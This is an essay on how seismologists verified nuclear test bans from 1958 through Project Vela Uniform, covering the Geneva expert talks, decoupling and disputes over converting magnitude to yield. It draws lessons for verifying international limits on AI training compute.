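# AI Verification Research and the Precedent of Test-Ban Seismology

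## What a test ban asked of seismology and what an AI agreement would ask of verification

AI verification research is the search for ways to check whether parties to an AI agreement are keeping it. Test-ban seismology served the same purpose for agreements on nuclear testing. From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated over a ban on nuclear tests, and they could not judge its value without knowing whether a hidden underground explosion would be detected. Seismologists were best placed to answer this, though until then they had mostly studied earthquakes, at a few dozen institutions around the world. They gained money, influence and seats at the negotiations because governments needed their expertise. AI experts might gain a similar role if governments come to want limits on AI that only specialists can check.

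Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, compares AI verification to test-ban monitoring in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. He credits a network of 300 monitoring stations with making a complete test ban possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) treats test bans as one of three families of nuclear agreement with lessons for AI. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control managed.

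### Finding an explosion under the ground

A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide because it sends out sound and radio waves and scatters radioactive debris. An explosion at sea also makes a noise that water carries a long way. The debris also made testing a public issue. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific with a yield of 15 megatons (the energy of 15 million tons of TNT) contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Testing underground contains the debris and so hides most of the evidence. The United States first managed this in September 1957 with Rainier, a test of 1.7 kilotons (kt, thousands of tons of TNT) in Nevada. Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) that Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed that seismic waves were the only means of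 detecting a test buried deep enough to keep its debris below the surface.

Seismic waves are vibrations that spread through the Earth from a sudden disturbance of the rock. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along its surface. The fastest body waves, called P waves, squeeze and stretch the rock in their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S waves arrive later and shake the rock from side to side. An analyst can locate the source by comparing when the P wave arrived at several stations.

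Detection means noticing that an event occurred and locating it. Identification means telling what kind of event it was, which was the hard part. Stations in Japan and Sweden picked up a 3 kt American test in New Mexico in 1961, so distance alone did little to hide a test. But stations also pick up earthquakes, which are frequent. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, about 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year, some 183 of them on what was then Soviet land. At magnitude 3 and above, the figures are 59,000 and 1,400. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so waves are a tenth the size at one magnitude lower, and each such step down adds enough small events to make the total to identify roughly eight times larger.

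Seismologists identify events by elimination, starting with position, which is enough to identify most of them as earthquakes. An event beneath the ocean is an earthquake if underwater microphones recorded no explosion. So is anything deeper than 15 kilometres, since the deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 had been about 2.5 kilometres down and hardly any borehole in the world went below 10. For the remaining events, seismologists compare the waves. An explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock almost equally in all directions, which produces mainly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other along a fault, usually over a much larger area, which produces stronger S waves and surface waves. Analysts therefore compare the magnitude computed from the body waves with the one computed from the surface waves. Earthquakes have surface waves more than six times as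 large, on average, as explosions of the same body-wave magnitude. Richards and Zavales cite work on events of magnitude 4.5 and above in which position identified 90% as earthquakes and this comparison classified the other 10%. Seismologists worked out the method in the early 1960s, too late to affect the negotiations of 1958 to 1963.

Using surface waves to tell explosions from earthquakes is less reliable for small events, because the waves are hard to detect above the background noise. Chemical blasts in mines add to the difficulty because they are also explosions and produce signals much like those of small nuclear tests.

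A treaty that permits small tests and forbids large ones sets its limit in kilotons, so seismologists must also convert magnitude to yield. The conversion has the form m = a + b log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rock. Richards and Zavales give m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for one common kind of rock at the Nevada Test Site and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for part of the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A magnitude of 4.75 therefore means about 10 kt in Nevada and only 2.5 kt in Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of that magnitude would overstate its yield fourfold.

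### Two kinds of mistake

Verification means confirming that the parties to an agreement comply and catching them if they do not. It can fail by missing a violation or by mistaking something innocent for one. The Office of Technology Assessment worked through an example with a legal limit of 150 kt and a method accurate to within a factor of two, 95 times in 100. Suppose the Soviet Union carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kt, all legal. The chance that at least one would read 225 kt or more is 92%. A government that took such a reading as proof would accuse an innocent party, while one that ignored every reading below 300 kt would miss some real violations. Seismologists can work out how often each mistake will happen, but they have no special authority on which is worse. The study therefore held that nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without judging how much risk is acceptable.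 Officials have often left that judgement to scientists anyway. Richards and Zavales trace this practice back to 1958 and regard it as a standing problem of the test-ban debate.

"Threshold" can mean two things in this debate: a legal threshold is the size above which a treaty forbids an activity, and a monitoring threshold is the size down to which a network can detect and identify events with confidence. The monitoring threshold depends heavily on whether the other side is hiding something. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismic networks could identify explosions below 1 kt if no one tried to conceal them. If a country was intent on cheating, for instance by setting off a test in a large cavity to muffle it (decoupling), almost all experts still agreed that monitoring worked well down to 10 kt.

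Verification depends on access as well as instruments. National technical means are the monitoring a state can do on its own without entering the other side's territory, using tools such as satellites or seismometers beyond the border. On-site inspections and stations inside the other country provide more information, but they need that country's consent, and Soviet negotiators said inspectors would help American espionage.

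### What there is to check about AI

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference uses the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, without changing the parameters. Both consist largely of multiplications and additions, and both run on AI chips, which perform many of these operations at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling, and wire them together into clusters that can work on a single job. "Compute" means both this computing work, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the chips that do it. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would perform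 about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days.

Most proposals for verification start from compute. Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, says in the Center for Humane Technology podcast that this is because anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, while chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. According to Fist, NVIDIA designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, and TSMC manufactures 90% of those.

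An agreement might forbid training runs above a certain number of operations. It might require states to declare every large cluster, so that an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever it was doing. Or it might forbid the wide release of a model that fails a safety test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test for how far a model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Baker had earlier suggested a rule that would require training to stop once the model reached a set level of skill at cyberattacks.

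Verifying the limits on training and on clusters poses much the same problem as seismic monitoring. Inspectors have to detect that a large cluster exists and is running, then determine whether it is training a model, running a finished one, or doing other work. Mistaking a climate simulation for a training run would be a false alarm. Baker and colleagues split the task according to what the operator has declared. For declared work, inspectors check that the models and test results were produced as the operator says. For undeclared work, they check that known data centres have no unexplained hours of use and that no hidden data centres exist.

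Seismic waves cross borders without the testing state's consent, whereas nothing comparable leaves a data centre. A satellite can photograph the building, but to learn what the chips inside are computing, an outsider needs either a spy or access to the chips, their cables, their power supply or their records. AI verification would therefore depend on the other side's cooperation from the beginning, while seismologists could do a good deal without it.

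An AI agreement would also leave a gap between what the rule limits and what the parties fear. A test ban forbids the explosion itself, so identifying one establishes a violation. The size of a training run is only a rough proxy for what the resulting model can do, and Baker and colleagues say that someone would need to show separately that a technical rule addresses the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. This seems right about safety tests and about attempts to read a model's intentions from its parameters, but it is less convincing about chips, because inspectors can count them and measure their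 power use.

### When governments cannot do without experts

Governments do not always listen to people with relevant knowledge. In his *Introduction* to a special issue on epistemic communities, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share certain values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging knowledge, and a policy aim. He argued that governments turn to these networks when they are unsure what their own and other states' choices will lead to. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea to American arms control specialists. Washington adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to Moscow and ended up in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The community Adler described was a collection of factions united mostly against common rivals, so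 open quarrels among test-ban scientists do not by themselves rule them out as an epistemic community. The concept still calls for some caution, because Cross (2013), reviewing two decades of work in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most studies dealt with scientists and with one case at a time, which is a poor way to learn how often experts fail to get what they want.

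Influence is also weaker than indispensability, the position of experts when governments cannot settle a question they care about without them. Four questions help to tell the two apart in any particular case:

- Did a government make a decision wait on the technical answer?
- Could only specialists give that answer?
- Did the rival government accept it?
- Did it change what was agreed?

A government will usually pay for research when it is waiting for an answer that only specialists can give. But if the rival government rejects the findings, they remain just one delegation's argument, and even findings that everyone accepts may not change the agreement the governments sign.

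Whether specialists can answer at all depends on how developed their methods are. AI methods can be placed on a scale that runs from a proposal on paper, through a laboratory test, a test against a deceptive operator and a trial in a working data centre, to use by states. Some of these steps are harder than others. In seismology, the possibility of evasion accounted for the difference between 1 kt and 10 kt, so a method that works on honest operators may still be far from one that a government would rely on. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that many of the technologies they reviewed had yet to be built or stress-tested, and they called for pilot programmes and for red teaming, in which people attack a method to find its weaknesses. Methods that rely on people fit this scale less well. A programme to protect whistleblowers needs no new technology and could start soon, but how much it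 would uncover depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

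## The Geneva expert talks of 1958 and 1959

Seismologists came into the test-ban talks because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what to settle first. Since 1946 the United States had insisted on a working control system before any disarmament agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower dismissed this as a gimmick. But the offer was popular around the world and the United States was about to start its own test series, so Eisenhower needed a reply that sounded constructive but did not interfere with those tests.

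On 28 April 1958, Eisenhower asked Khrushchev why technical people could not first agree on how each side would know if the other was cheating (*Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*). He called such studies "the necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. According to the historian Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, this made scientists' agreement on a monitoring system a condition for political talks. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) summarises Khrushchev's earlier objection, in a letter of 22 April, that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed and that studying controls would only cause delay. On 9 May he agreed to the studies, "in spite of our serious doubts", as Time quoted him. But Moscow maintained that if the experts agreed, the governments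 would have to stop testing, which Washington denied.

Eisenhower's condition gave the scientists a good deal of power, but it involved little planning. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed Eisenhower and many of his officials, found that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had thought Soviet acceptance extremely unlikely. The State Department sent the letter of 28 April without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, both of which opposed a test ban. Technical talks also suited a divided administration, because supporters and opponents of a ban could both agree to them. The decision on a ban therefore waited for a technical answer partly because the government was not ready to decide.

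### One explosion and three networks

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. Dulles told the Americans to treat it as a purely technical job and said he expected no need for political guidance. The State Department sent three fairly junior observers. The Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov, included a senior diplomat.

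Everything the experts knew about seismic waves from underground nuclear explosions came from the 1.7 kt Rainier test of 1957. The most distant station to record it was 3,700 km away in Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the station's record for that day contains many other signals of the same size. Around ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves comparable to Rainier's.

To tell an explosion from an earthquake, the Western experts trusted only one sign, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first P wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should drop first at some stations. The Western experts wanted a clear reading of this "first motion" at five stations. They also refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, because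 switching a few wires in a seismograph could make a rise look like a drop and disguise an explosion as an earthquake.

The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the network had to detect. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect the sound of atmospheric tests, with existing earthquake stations to help with underground ones. Western scientists estimated that these posts alone would identify 90% of underground explosions of 20 kt, half of those of 5 kt and 5% of those of 1 kt. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then used the five-station rule and a target of 90% at 1 kt to calculate that about 650 posts were needed. Fedorov made clear that Moscow would never accept so many. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, presented a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. This network would recognise about 90%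 of earthquakes as earthquakes when their signals were as strong as those of a 5 kt explosion, but only a small percentage at 1 kt. Each year, 20 to 100 events equivalent to 5 kt or more could still be explosions and would have to be inspected on site.

The scientists went from 650 posts to 170 by agreeing to miss more small explosions, not by using any new seismology. James Fisk, the American chairman, asked Washington whether the government could accept that risk, but Jacobson and Stein report that he never got the assurance. He had also suggested a report describing all three networks, which would have left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would agree only to a report with one. So a handful of scientists decided how much risk of cheating was acceptable under a treaty, because nobody with the authority to decide had done so.

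On 21 August the experts adopted a report recommending a network along the lines Penney had proposed, and declared that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville, who had served on the American panel that studied test detection that spring, counted three political concessions by the Soviet side. The Soviets accepted flights over their territory to collect radioactive debris, in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board; 15 to 20 control posts in their country, each with a staff of 30 or more; and the principle of on-site inspection. Scoville also noticed that they had pressed throughout for a network sensitive to 1 kt, whereas a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive one. He concluded that they did not then intend to test in secret.

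Eisenhower called the experts' finding "a most important conclusion", especially because Soviet scientists shared it, and offered to negotiate a treaty on the basis of their report. Diplomats met in Geneva on 31 October, and for the next three years their starting point was the network of 170 to 180 posts on land and sea. Scientists never again had as much influence on the test-ban talks. The report left open how to decide which suspicious events to inspect, and this question outlasted all the others. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

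### What Hardtack II changed

While the diplomats prepared, the United States carried out Hardtack II, a series of 37 tests in Nevada in October 1958. Barth counts seven underground explosions in the series, while Richards and Zavales count eight. Two of these explosions, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (about 20 kt), produced enough seismic data to check the experts' report, and the American seismologists concluded that the report had been too optimistic.

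The seismologists had two reasons for lowering their estimate of what the agreed network could do. The new readings suggested that the stations nearest Rainier had recorded unusually strong waves, so they lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Even this small correction mattered, because if a given explosion makes weaker waves than expected, analysts have to distinguish it from far more earthquakes. The seismologists also found first motion harder to read than they had thought, and now wanted it to be three times the background noise rather than twice. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the network would reach its 90% standard at about 20 kt rather than 5 kt.

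Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, then gave Congress the figures that most damaged the treaty's prospects. He testified that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions, whereas the experts' report had put the number at 20 to 100. Between 100 and 500 of Romney's total would occur in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true figure for those two countries was about zero.

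Richards and Zavales examine each part of Romney's estimate and find that all of them were too pessimistic. He estimated that there were 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, but the later count was 7,500. He thought the Geneva network would reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, whereas later seismologists would have said 3 to 3.5. The formula he was apparently using gave a 5 kt explosion a magnitude of 4.37, whereas the formulas accepted later give 4.49 for Nevada and 4.97 for the main Soviet test site. Far fewer earthquakes can be confused with an explosion of magnitude 4.97 than with one of 4.37. Some of the gap between his estimate and later ones reflects hindsight, since comparing surface waves with body waves was not yet a tested method. At the time, though, Congress had an estimate from a leading government expert, and no one could show that it was wrong.

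The Soviet Union at first refused to consider the new data, saying that the seismographs were not the type specified in 1958. In April 1959 Eisenhower tried to avoid the problem by offering to ban only tests in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev rejected this because it would let underground testing continue. In November he finally sent his seismologists back to Geneva.

### Technical Working Group 2

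The new meeting was called Technical Working Group 2. It lasted into December 1959, and the scientists could not agree on its purpose. The Americans had instructions to revise the 1958 estimates using the new data. Fedorov treated the 1958 report almost as a legal text and the American analysis as mere opinion.

The American and Soviet experts first argued over the instruments. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available for the purpose. Soviet specialists said that it distorted the signal and that both sides had agreed on a better design. Fisk answered that no existing instrument, Soviet ones included, met the 1958 specification. Barth found in the verbatim records that no Soviet scientist defended the Benioff and no American criticised it.

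The argument over data had more substance. Blanca's magnitude was an average of widely scattered readings from many stations. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave out two Californian stations with very low readings, along with all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion. Seismic waves do arrive weakly at roughly those distances, which seismologists call the shadow zone, because a layer in the upper mantle bends them away. Leaving those stations out raised Blanca's magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1. Romney replied that there was no seismological reason to drop them, and the Princeton mathematician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. Richards and Zavales, who give little weight to the complaint about instruments, take the Soviet criticism of the data seriously.

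From these choices each side derived its own formula relating magnitude M to yield Y in kilotons. The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y. For a 1 kt explosion the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2, so the Soviet scientists expected waves about three and a half times as large as the Americans did. At 20 kt the results are nearly equal, at 4.95 and 5.07. The two sides therefore disagreed almost entirely about small explosions, which a country violating a ban would be most likely to attempt.

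The disagreement grew when the two sides converted magnitudes into numbers of earthquakes. The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year exceed the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviets said 7,400 and later 3,000. By later counts, about 15,000 earthquakes a year exceed magnitude 3.65 and about 5,000 exceed 4.2, so the choice of formula explains only a factor of three in this eightfold gap. The rest must have come from how each side counted earthquakes and measured their magnitudes. At both steps, each delegation arrived at the figure that suited its government.

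### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

The American delegation also brought the new theory of decoupling. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and his colleagues calculated that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. At that maximum, a 300 kt explosion, twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would look like a 1 kt explosion.

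Hans Bethe, the physicist who presented the theory with Latter, was a prominent supporter of a test ban. At the 1958 conference he had read a paper purporting to prove that decoupling would not work. The Soviet scientists were furious. One argued that a cavity would make no difference to the signal, and another that it might even strengthen it. According to Barth, they dismissed the theory as speculation to the end. But a few days after the meeting, Fisk reported that the Soviets had accepted the theory and disputed only whether anyone could put it into practice, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of December 1959. Richards and Zavales describe the outcome the same way.

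Latter's factor of 300 was at least four times too high. An American review panel in 1959 thought ten more likely, and small chemical explosions in 1960 supported the principle but gave a factor below 300. In 1963 Romney was still telling Congress that the factor was 200. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), which covers an American allegation that China hid a test in this way, cites a 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences. The largest reduction on record is a factor of 70, in salt, and the review estimated 20 to 40 for other rock. Even a factor of 20 would reduce the signal of a 20 kt explosion to that of a 1 kt one, so the Americans were right that a treaty had to account for the possibility. But Frank Press, a seismologist in the American delegation, wrote in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban* (1960) that preparing a suitable cavity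 would take years and would be difficult to conceal from intelligence agents.

### Why the scientists divided by nationality

The working group ended without a joint conclusion, and the American, British and Soviet delegations each attached its own statement of views. Barth found that every scientist's final position matched his nationality. The Americans disagreed sharply about whether a test ban was a good idea, but Latter, who opposed one, and Bethe, who had campaigned for one, argued the same technical case.

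Barth found nothing in the records to show that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments, and nothing in the American instructions that told the scientists to stress disagreement. Fisk, however, told the cabinet officials that the Soviet delegation had worked under strict political instructions from the outset. The data were poor enough for honest people to read them in more than one way, and each side feared a different mistake. A scientist who distrusted Moscow would worry more about overrating the network, while one whose government wanted a treaty quickly would worry more about underrating it.

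What happened next suggests that the Soviet government, at least, did limit what its scientists could agree to. In May 1960 the two sides' scientists met again to plan joint research on detection. Press was surprised at how far the Soviet scientists went. They supported the programme, agreed to take part and accepted the use of nuclear explosions, provided they could open each device beforehand to check that it was not a new weapon. They refused any tests of decoupling, saying frankly that it was morally wrong to look for better ways to hide explosions. Within weeks the Soviet government had disowned them. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the American Secretary of State's regret that the Soviet government now denied any plan to join the research.

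### One magnitude, several yields

The working group's failure changed the American position almost at once. According to State Department notes, Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles, told colleagues that about 90% of detected events would qualify for inspection under the American criteria, which meant thousands a year at 1 kt and above. He favoured banning underground tests only above a certain size, defined by seismic magnitude instead of yield. Fisk had told him that the two sides disagreed about how to convert signals into kilotons, but that seismologists generally agreed on how to measure the signals.

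On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a test limit of seismic magnitude 4.75. In March the Soviet Union accepted it, on condition that nobody tested below the limit while joint research went on. As the formulas show, nobody knew how many kilotons that magnitude corresponded to.

| Formula | Magnitude of a 1 kt explosion | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1959: 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | about 13 kt |
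| Soviet, 1959: 4.2 + (2/3) log Y | 4.20 | about 7 kt |
| American, 1960: 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | 3.90 | about 19 kt |
| Nevada, published 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | about 10 kt |
| East Kazakhstan, published 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | about 2.5 kt |

The delegations of 1959 also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use, so the top two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. For a 1 kt explosion in Nevada, the later value of 3.92 is almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet figures. But verifying a treaty would have meant monitoring Soviet explosions in Soviet rock, where even the Soviet formula underestimated the magnitude.

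American officials believed in 1960 that their proposed limit would allow tests of up to about 19 kt. At what became the main Soviet test site, in East Kazakhstan, the largest test allowed would have been about a quarter of the size allowed in Nevada. The Soviet government had accepted the limit.

An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported waves as strong as those from 5 kt under Rainier's conditions. Richards and Zavales say seismologists today would expect this result. At the time, Latter said he did not accept the Soviet statement because it came without confirming details. The Americans first saw clearly that the conversion varies from place to place when their own 3 kt Gnome test in New Mexico, in December 1961, produced stronger signals than the 5 kt Logan test had in Nevada.

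### Bargaining over inspections

The American proposal of 1960 also replaced inspection of every suspicious event with a yearly quota of about 30% of the unidentified events, or roughly twenty visits to the Soviet Union. In 1961 the Soviet Union offered three visits. It had always said the number was a political matter, while the West claimed to derive it from seismology.

American officials had usually estimated that 60 to 100 seismic events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union would remain unidentified. If there were 60 and inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have a one-in-three chance of being inspected under a quota of twenty, and a one-in-twenty chance under a quota of three. By the summer of 1962, a new American research programme had cut the estimate to between 10 and 15. Jacobson and Stein observe that the United States had been asking for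 12 to 20 inspections to cover 10 to 15 events. Its own 30% rule would have produced three to five inspections, close to what Moscow was offering.

By then the United States had withdrawn the limit of 4.75 and wanted to ban underground tests of every size. It expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, so a quota of three again seemed too small. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 inspections and Khrushchev offered 2 to 3. Their officials also discussed sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. The United States thought seven might be enough, and the Soviet Union would allow three.

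Inspectors also needed to know where to go. When American scientists applied their negotiating rules to the signals from the Gnome explosion, the area that inspectors would have had the right to visit did not include the explosion site. They also computed a depth of about 130 km, although the bomb had gone off about 350 metres down. If they had not already known it was an explosion, they would have classed it as an earthquake.

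Better data brought the number of inspections the United States demanded down from about twenty to between eight and ten. But no finding could settle how many foreign inspectors Khrushchev should tolerate or what chance of undetected cheating the US Senate should accept. Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have approved a comprehensive ban even with a number of inspections that suited Moscow. Washington had also lost faith in expert conferences. When it had new seismic results to present in 1962, it sent scientists to Geneva to explain them informally to the neutral delegations instead of asking for another joint working group. Jacobson and Stein attribute this to Technical Working Group 2, after which American policymakers seriously doubted that scientists could stay out of politics in such a setting.

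### The treaty of 1963

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a second, much shorter draft, which banned tests everywhere except underground and included no control system. The Soviet Union rejected it because it allowed underground tests. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban of this kind. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and began with a final attempt at a comprehensive ban. Press was the only seismologist in the American delegation. When the Americans asked to meet Soviet seismologists, they were told that all of them were away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the delegations gave up on a comprehensive ban and turned to the short draft.

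They initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) on 25 July. It forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It has five short articles and does not mention verification. The parties assumed that each could monitor the others by national technical means.

Seismology affected the treaty mainly because people doubted that it could detect underground tests, which helped to keep those tests out of the ban. Some of those doubts rested on figures that later proved badly wrong. Yet better figures alone might not have brought underground tests into the ban. Khrushchev had turned down a similar partial ban in 1959, and he changed his position more because of the Cuban missile crisis than because of any result in seismology. Once the governments wanted an agreement, they chose one that did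 not depend on the disputed science.

The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had supported it on four conditions, including an extensive programme of underground tests and a better American ability to detect violations.

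## Project Vela Uniform and the dispute over the Threshold Test Ban

The research that the Joint Chiefs wanted had begun four years earlier, when the Geneva talks first ran into trouble. At the State Department's request, Eisenhower's science adviser James Killian appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement, led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner. The Berkner Panel reported in March 1959 that better equipment could restore much of the capability of the network agreed in 1958. With 100 seismometers at each control post instead of ten, analysts could read first motion much more easily. Unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions could identify 98% of events the size of a 1 kt explosion.

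The panel also wanted to build up seismology itself. It asked for modern instruments at 100 to 200 of the world's existing stations and a budget of about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Richards and Zavales put earlier US support for pure seismology at about $0.7 million a year. The government paid what the panel had recommended for seismology, about 26 times as much as before. It put off the nuclear explosions because it could not agree with the Soviet Union on safeguards against using them to develop weapons.

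The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) ran the new programme, called Project Vela Uniform. American negotiators needed better evidence about what a network could detect, but the government also wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing, with or without a treaty. Monitoring improved most after 1963, when the LTBT left underground testing legal and the United States had to follow Soviet tests from outside the country. A government that wanted to know what a rival's data centres were doing would have a similar reason to pay for AI verification, even if it had no interest in an agreement.

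### Identical instruments

Before Vela, seismologists were better at timing a distant wave than at measuring its size. According to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, at the end of the Second World War most of the world's observatories lacked calibrated instruments with a uniform response. The same wave could therefore leave a large trace at one station and a small one at another. The records were on paper and rarely left the institution that owned them.

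Vela paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, whose stations all had the same equipment and recorded continuously. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed the first set of instruments in 1961 and had 52 sets in place by the next year. The network grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. Its earthquake records gave important support to the theory of global tectonics, which transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s. *Seismograph diplomacy* adds that the United States presented the network to host countries as an advance in basic seismology, without telling them its full surveillance purpose.

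Six of the new stations, along with a Swedish station, recorded the first Soviet underground nuclear test on 11 October 1961. Better data also showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than the 100 that American officials had estimated by extrapolating from records made in 1932 and 1936. The lower figure helps to explain why the American estimate of unidentified events fell so sharply in 1962.

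Vela also produced evidence on how hard it would be to hide a test. An explosion in loose, dry sediment made a signal only a seventh as large as one in tuff, the soft volcanic rock used for most Nevada tests, though it would probably leave a visible hollow at the surface. Decoupling turned out to be slow and expensive. In 1962 Vela's engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though they did not need to keep it secret.

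### Comparing two magnitudes

First motion, the sign the Western experts had relied on in 1958, proved very unreliable. The P wave often emerges so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell whether the ground first moved up or down.

Comparing body waves with surface waves was the method that worked. An analyst measures P waves with a period of about one second to get the body-wave magnitude, mb, and surface waves with a period of about twenty seconds to get the surface-wave magnitude, Ms.

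An earthquake's surface waves are on average about six times as large as those of an explosion with the same mb, but the difference can be much greater. Longshot, an 80 kt American test under the Alaskan island of Amchitka in 1965, had an Ms of 3.9. Seismologists would have expected an earthquake with the same mb to have an Ms of about 6.1, with surface waves some 160 times as large. They then compared Ms with mb to identify two events in southern Algeria as nuclear explosions.

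The comparison requires surface waves strong enough to measure and instruments similar enough to average readings from different stations. The standard network met both conditions for events down to about mb 4.5. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the monitoring capability the United States had wanted for a comprehensive ban in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

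Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, recall that from 1965 to 1970 seismologists were showing they could identify explosions down to about 10 to 15 kt in hard rock. Representatives of the American weapons laboratories repeatedly called this insignificant, saying that designers could develop a full-sized weapon without testing above 10 to 20 kt. The objection had merit, because a thermonuclear weapon contains a smaller nuclear bomb, the primary, which sets off the main stage, and Evernden and Marsh themselves thought that most primaries had yields in about that range. A country could therefore learn a good deal from tests near the smallest that seismologists could identify. But the objection also raised the standard for a verifiable ban about as fast as seismologists could meet it.

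### Working for the Defense Department

Vela made seismologists dependent on the Defense Department, which had opposed a test ban. Jih (2024) writes in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban* that department bodies led by DARPA developed the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations from the programme's beginning. This gave seismologists a permanent place in policy, but some of their most relevant work became secret. Results from 1971 showing that the comparison of magnitudes worked below mb 4 in Nevada came out only several years later. In 1988 the exact formulas the government used to convert Soviet magnitudes into yields were still classified.

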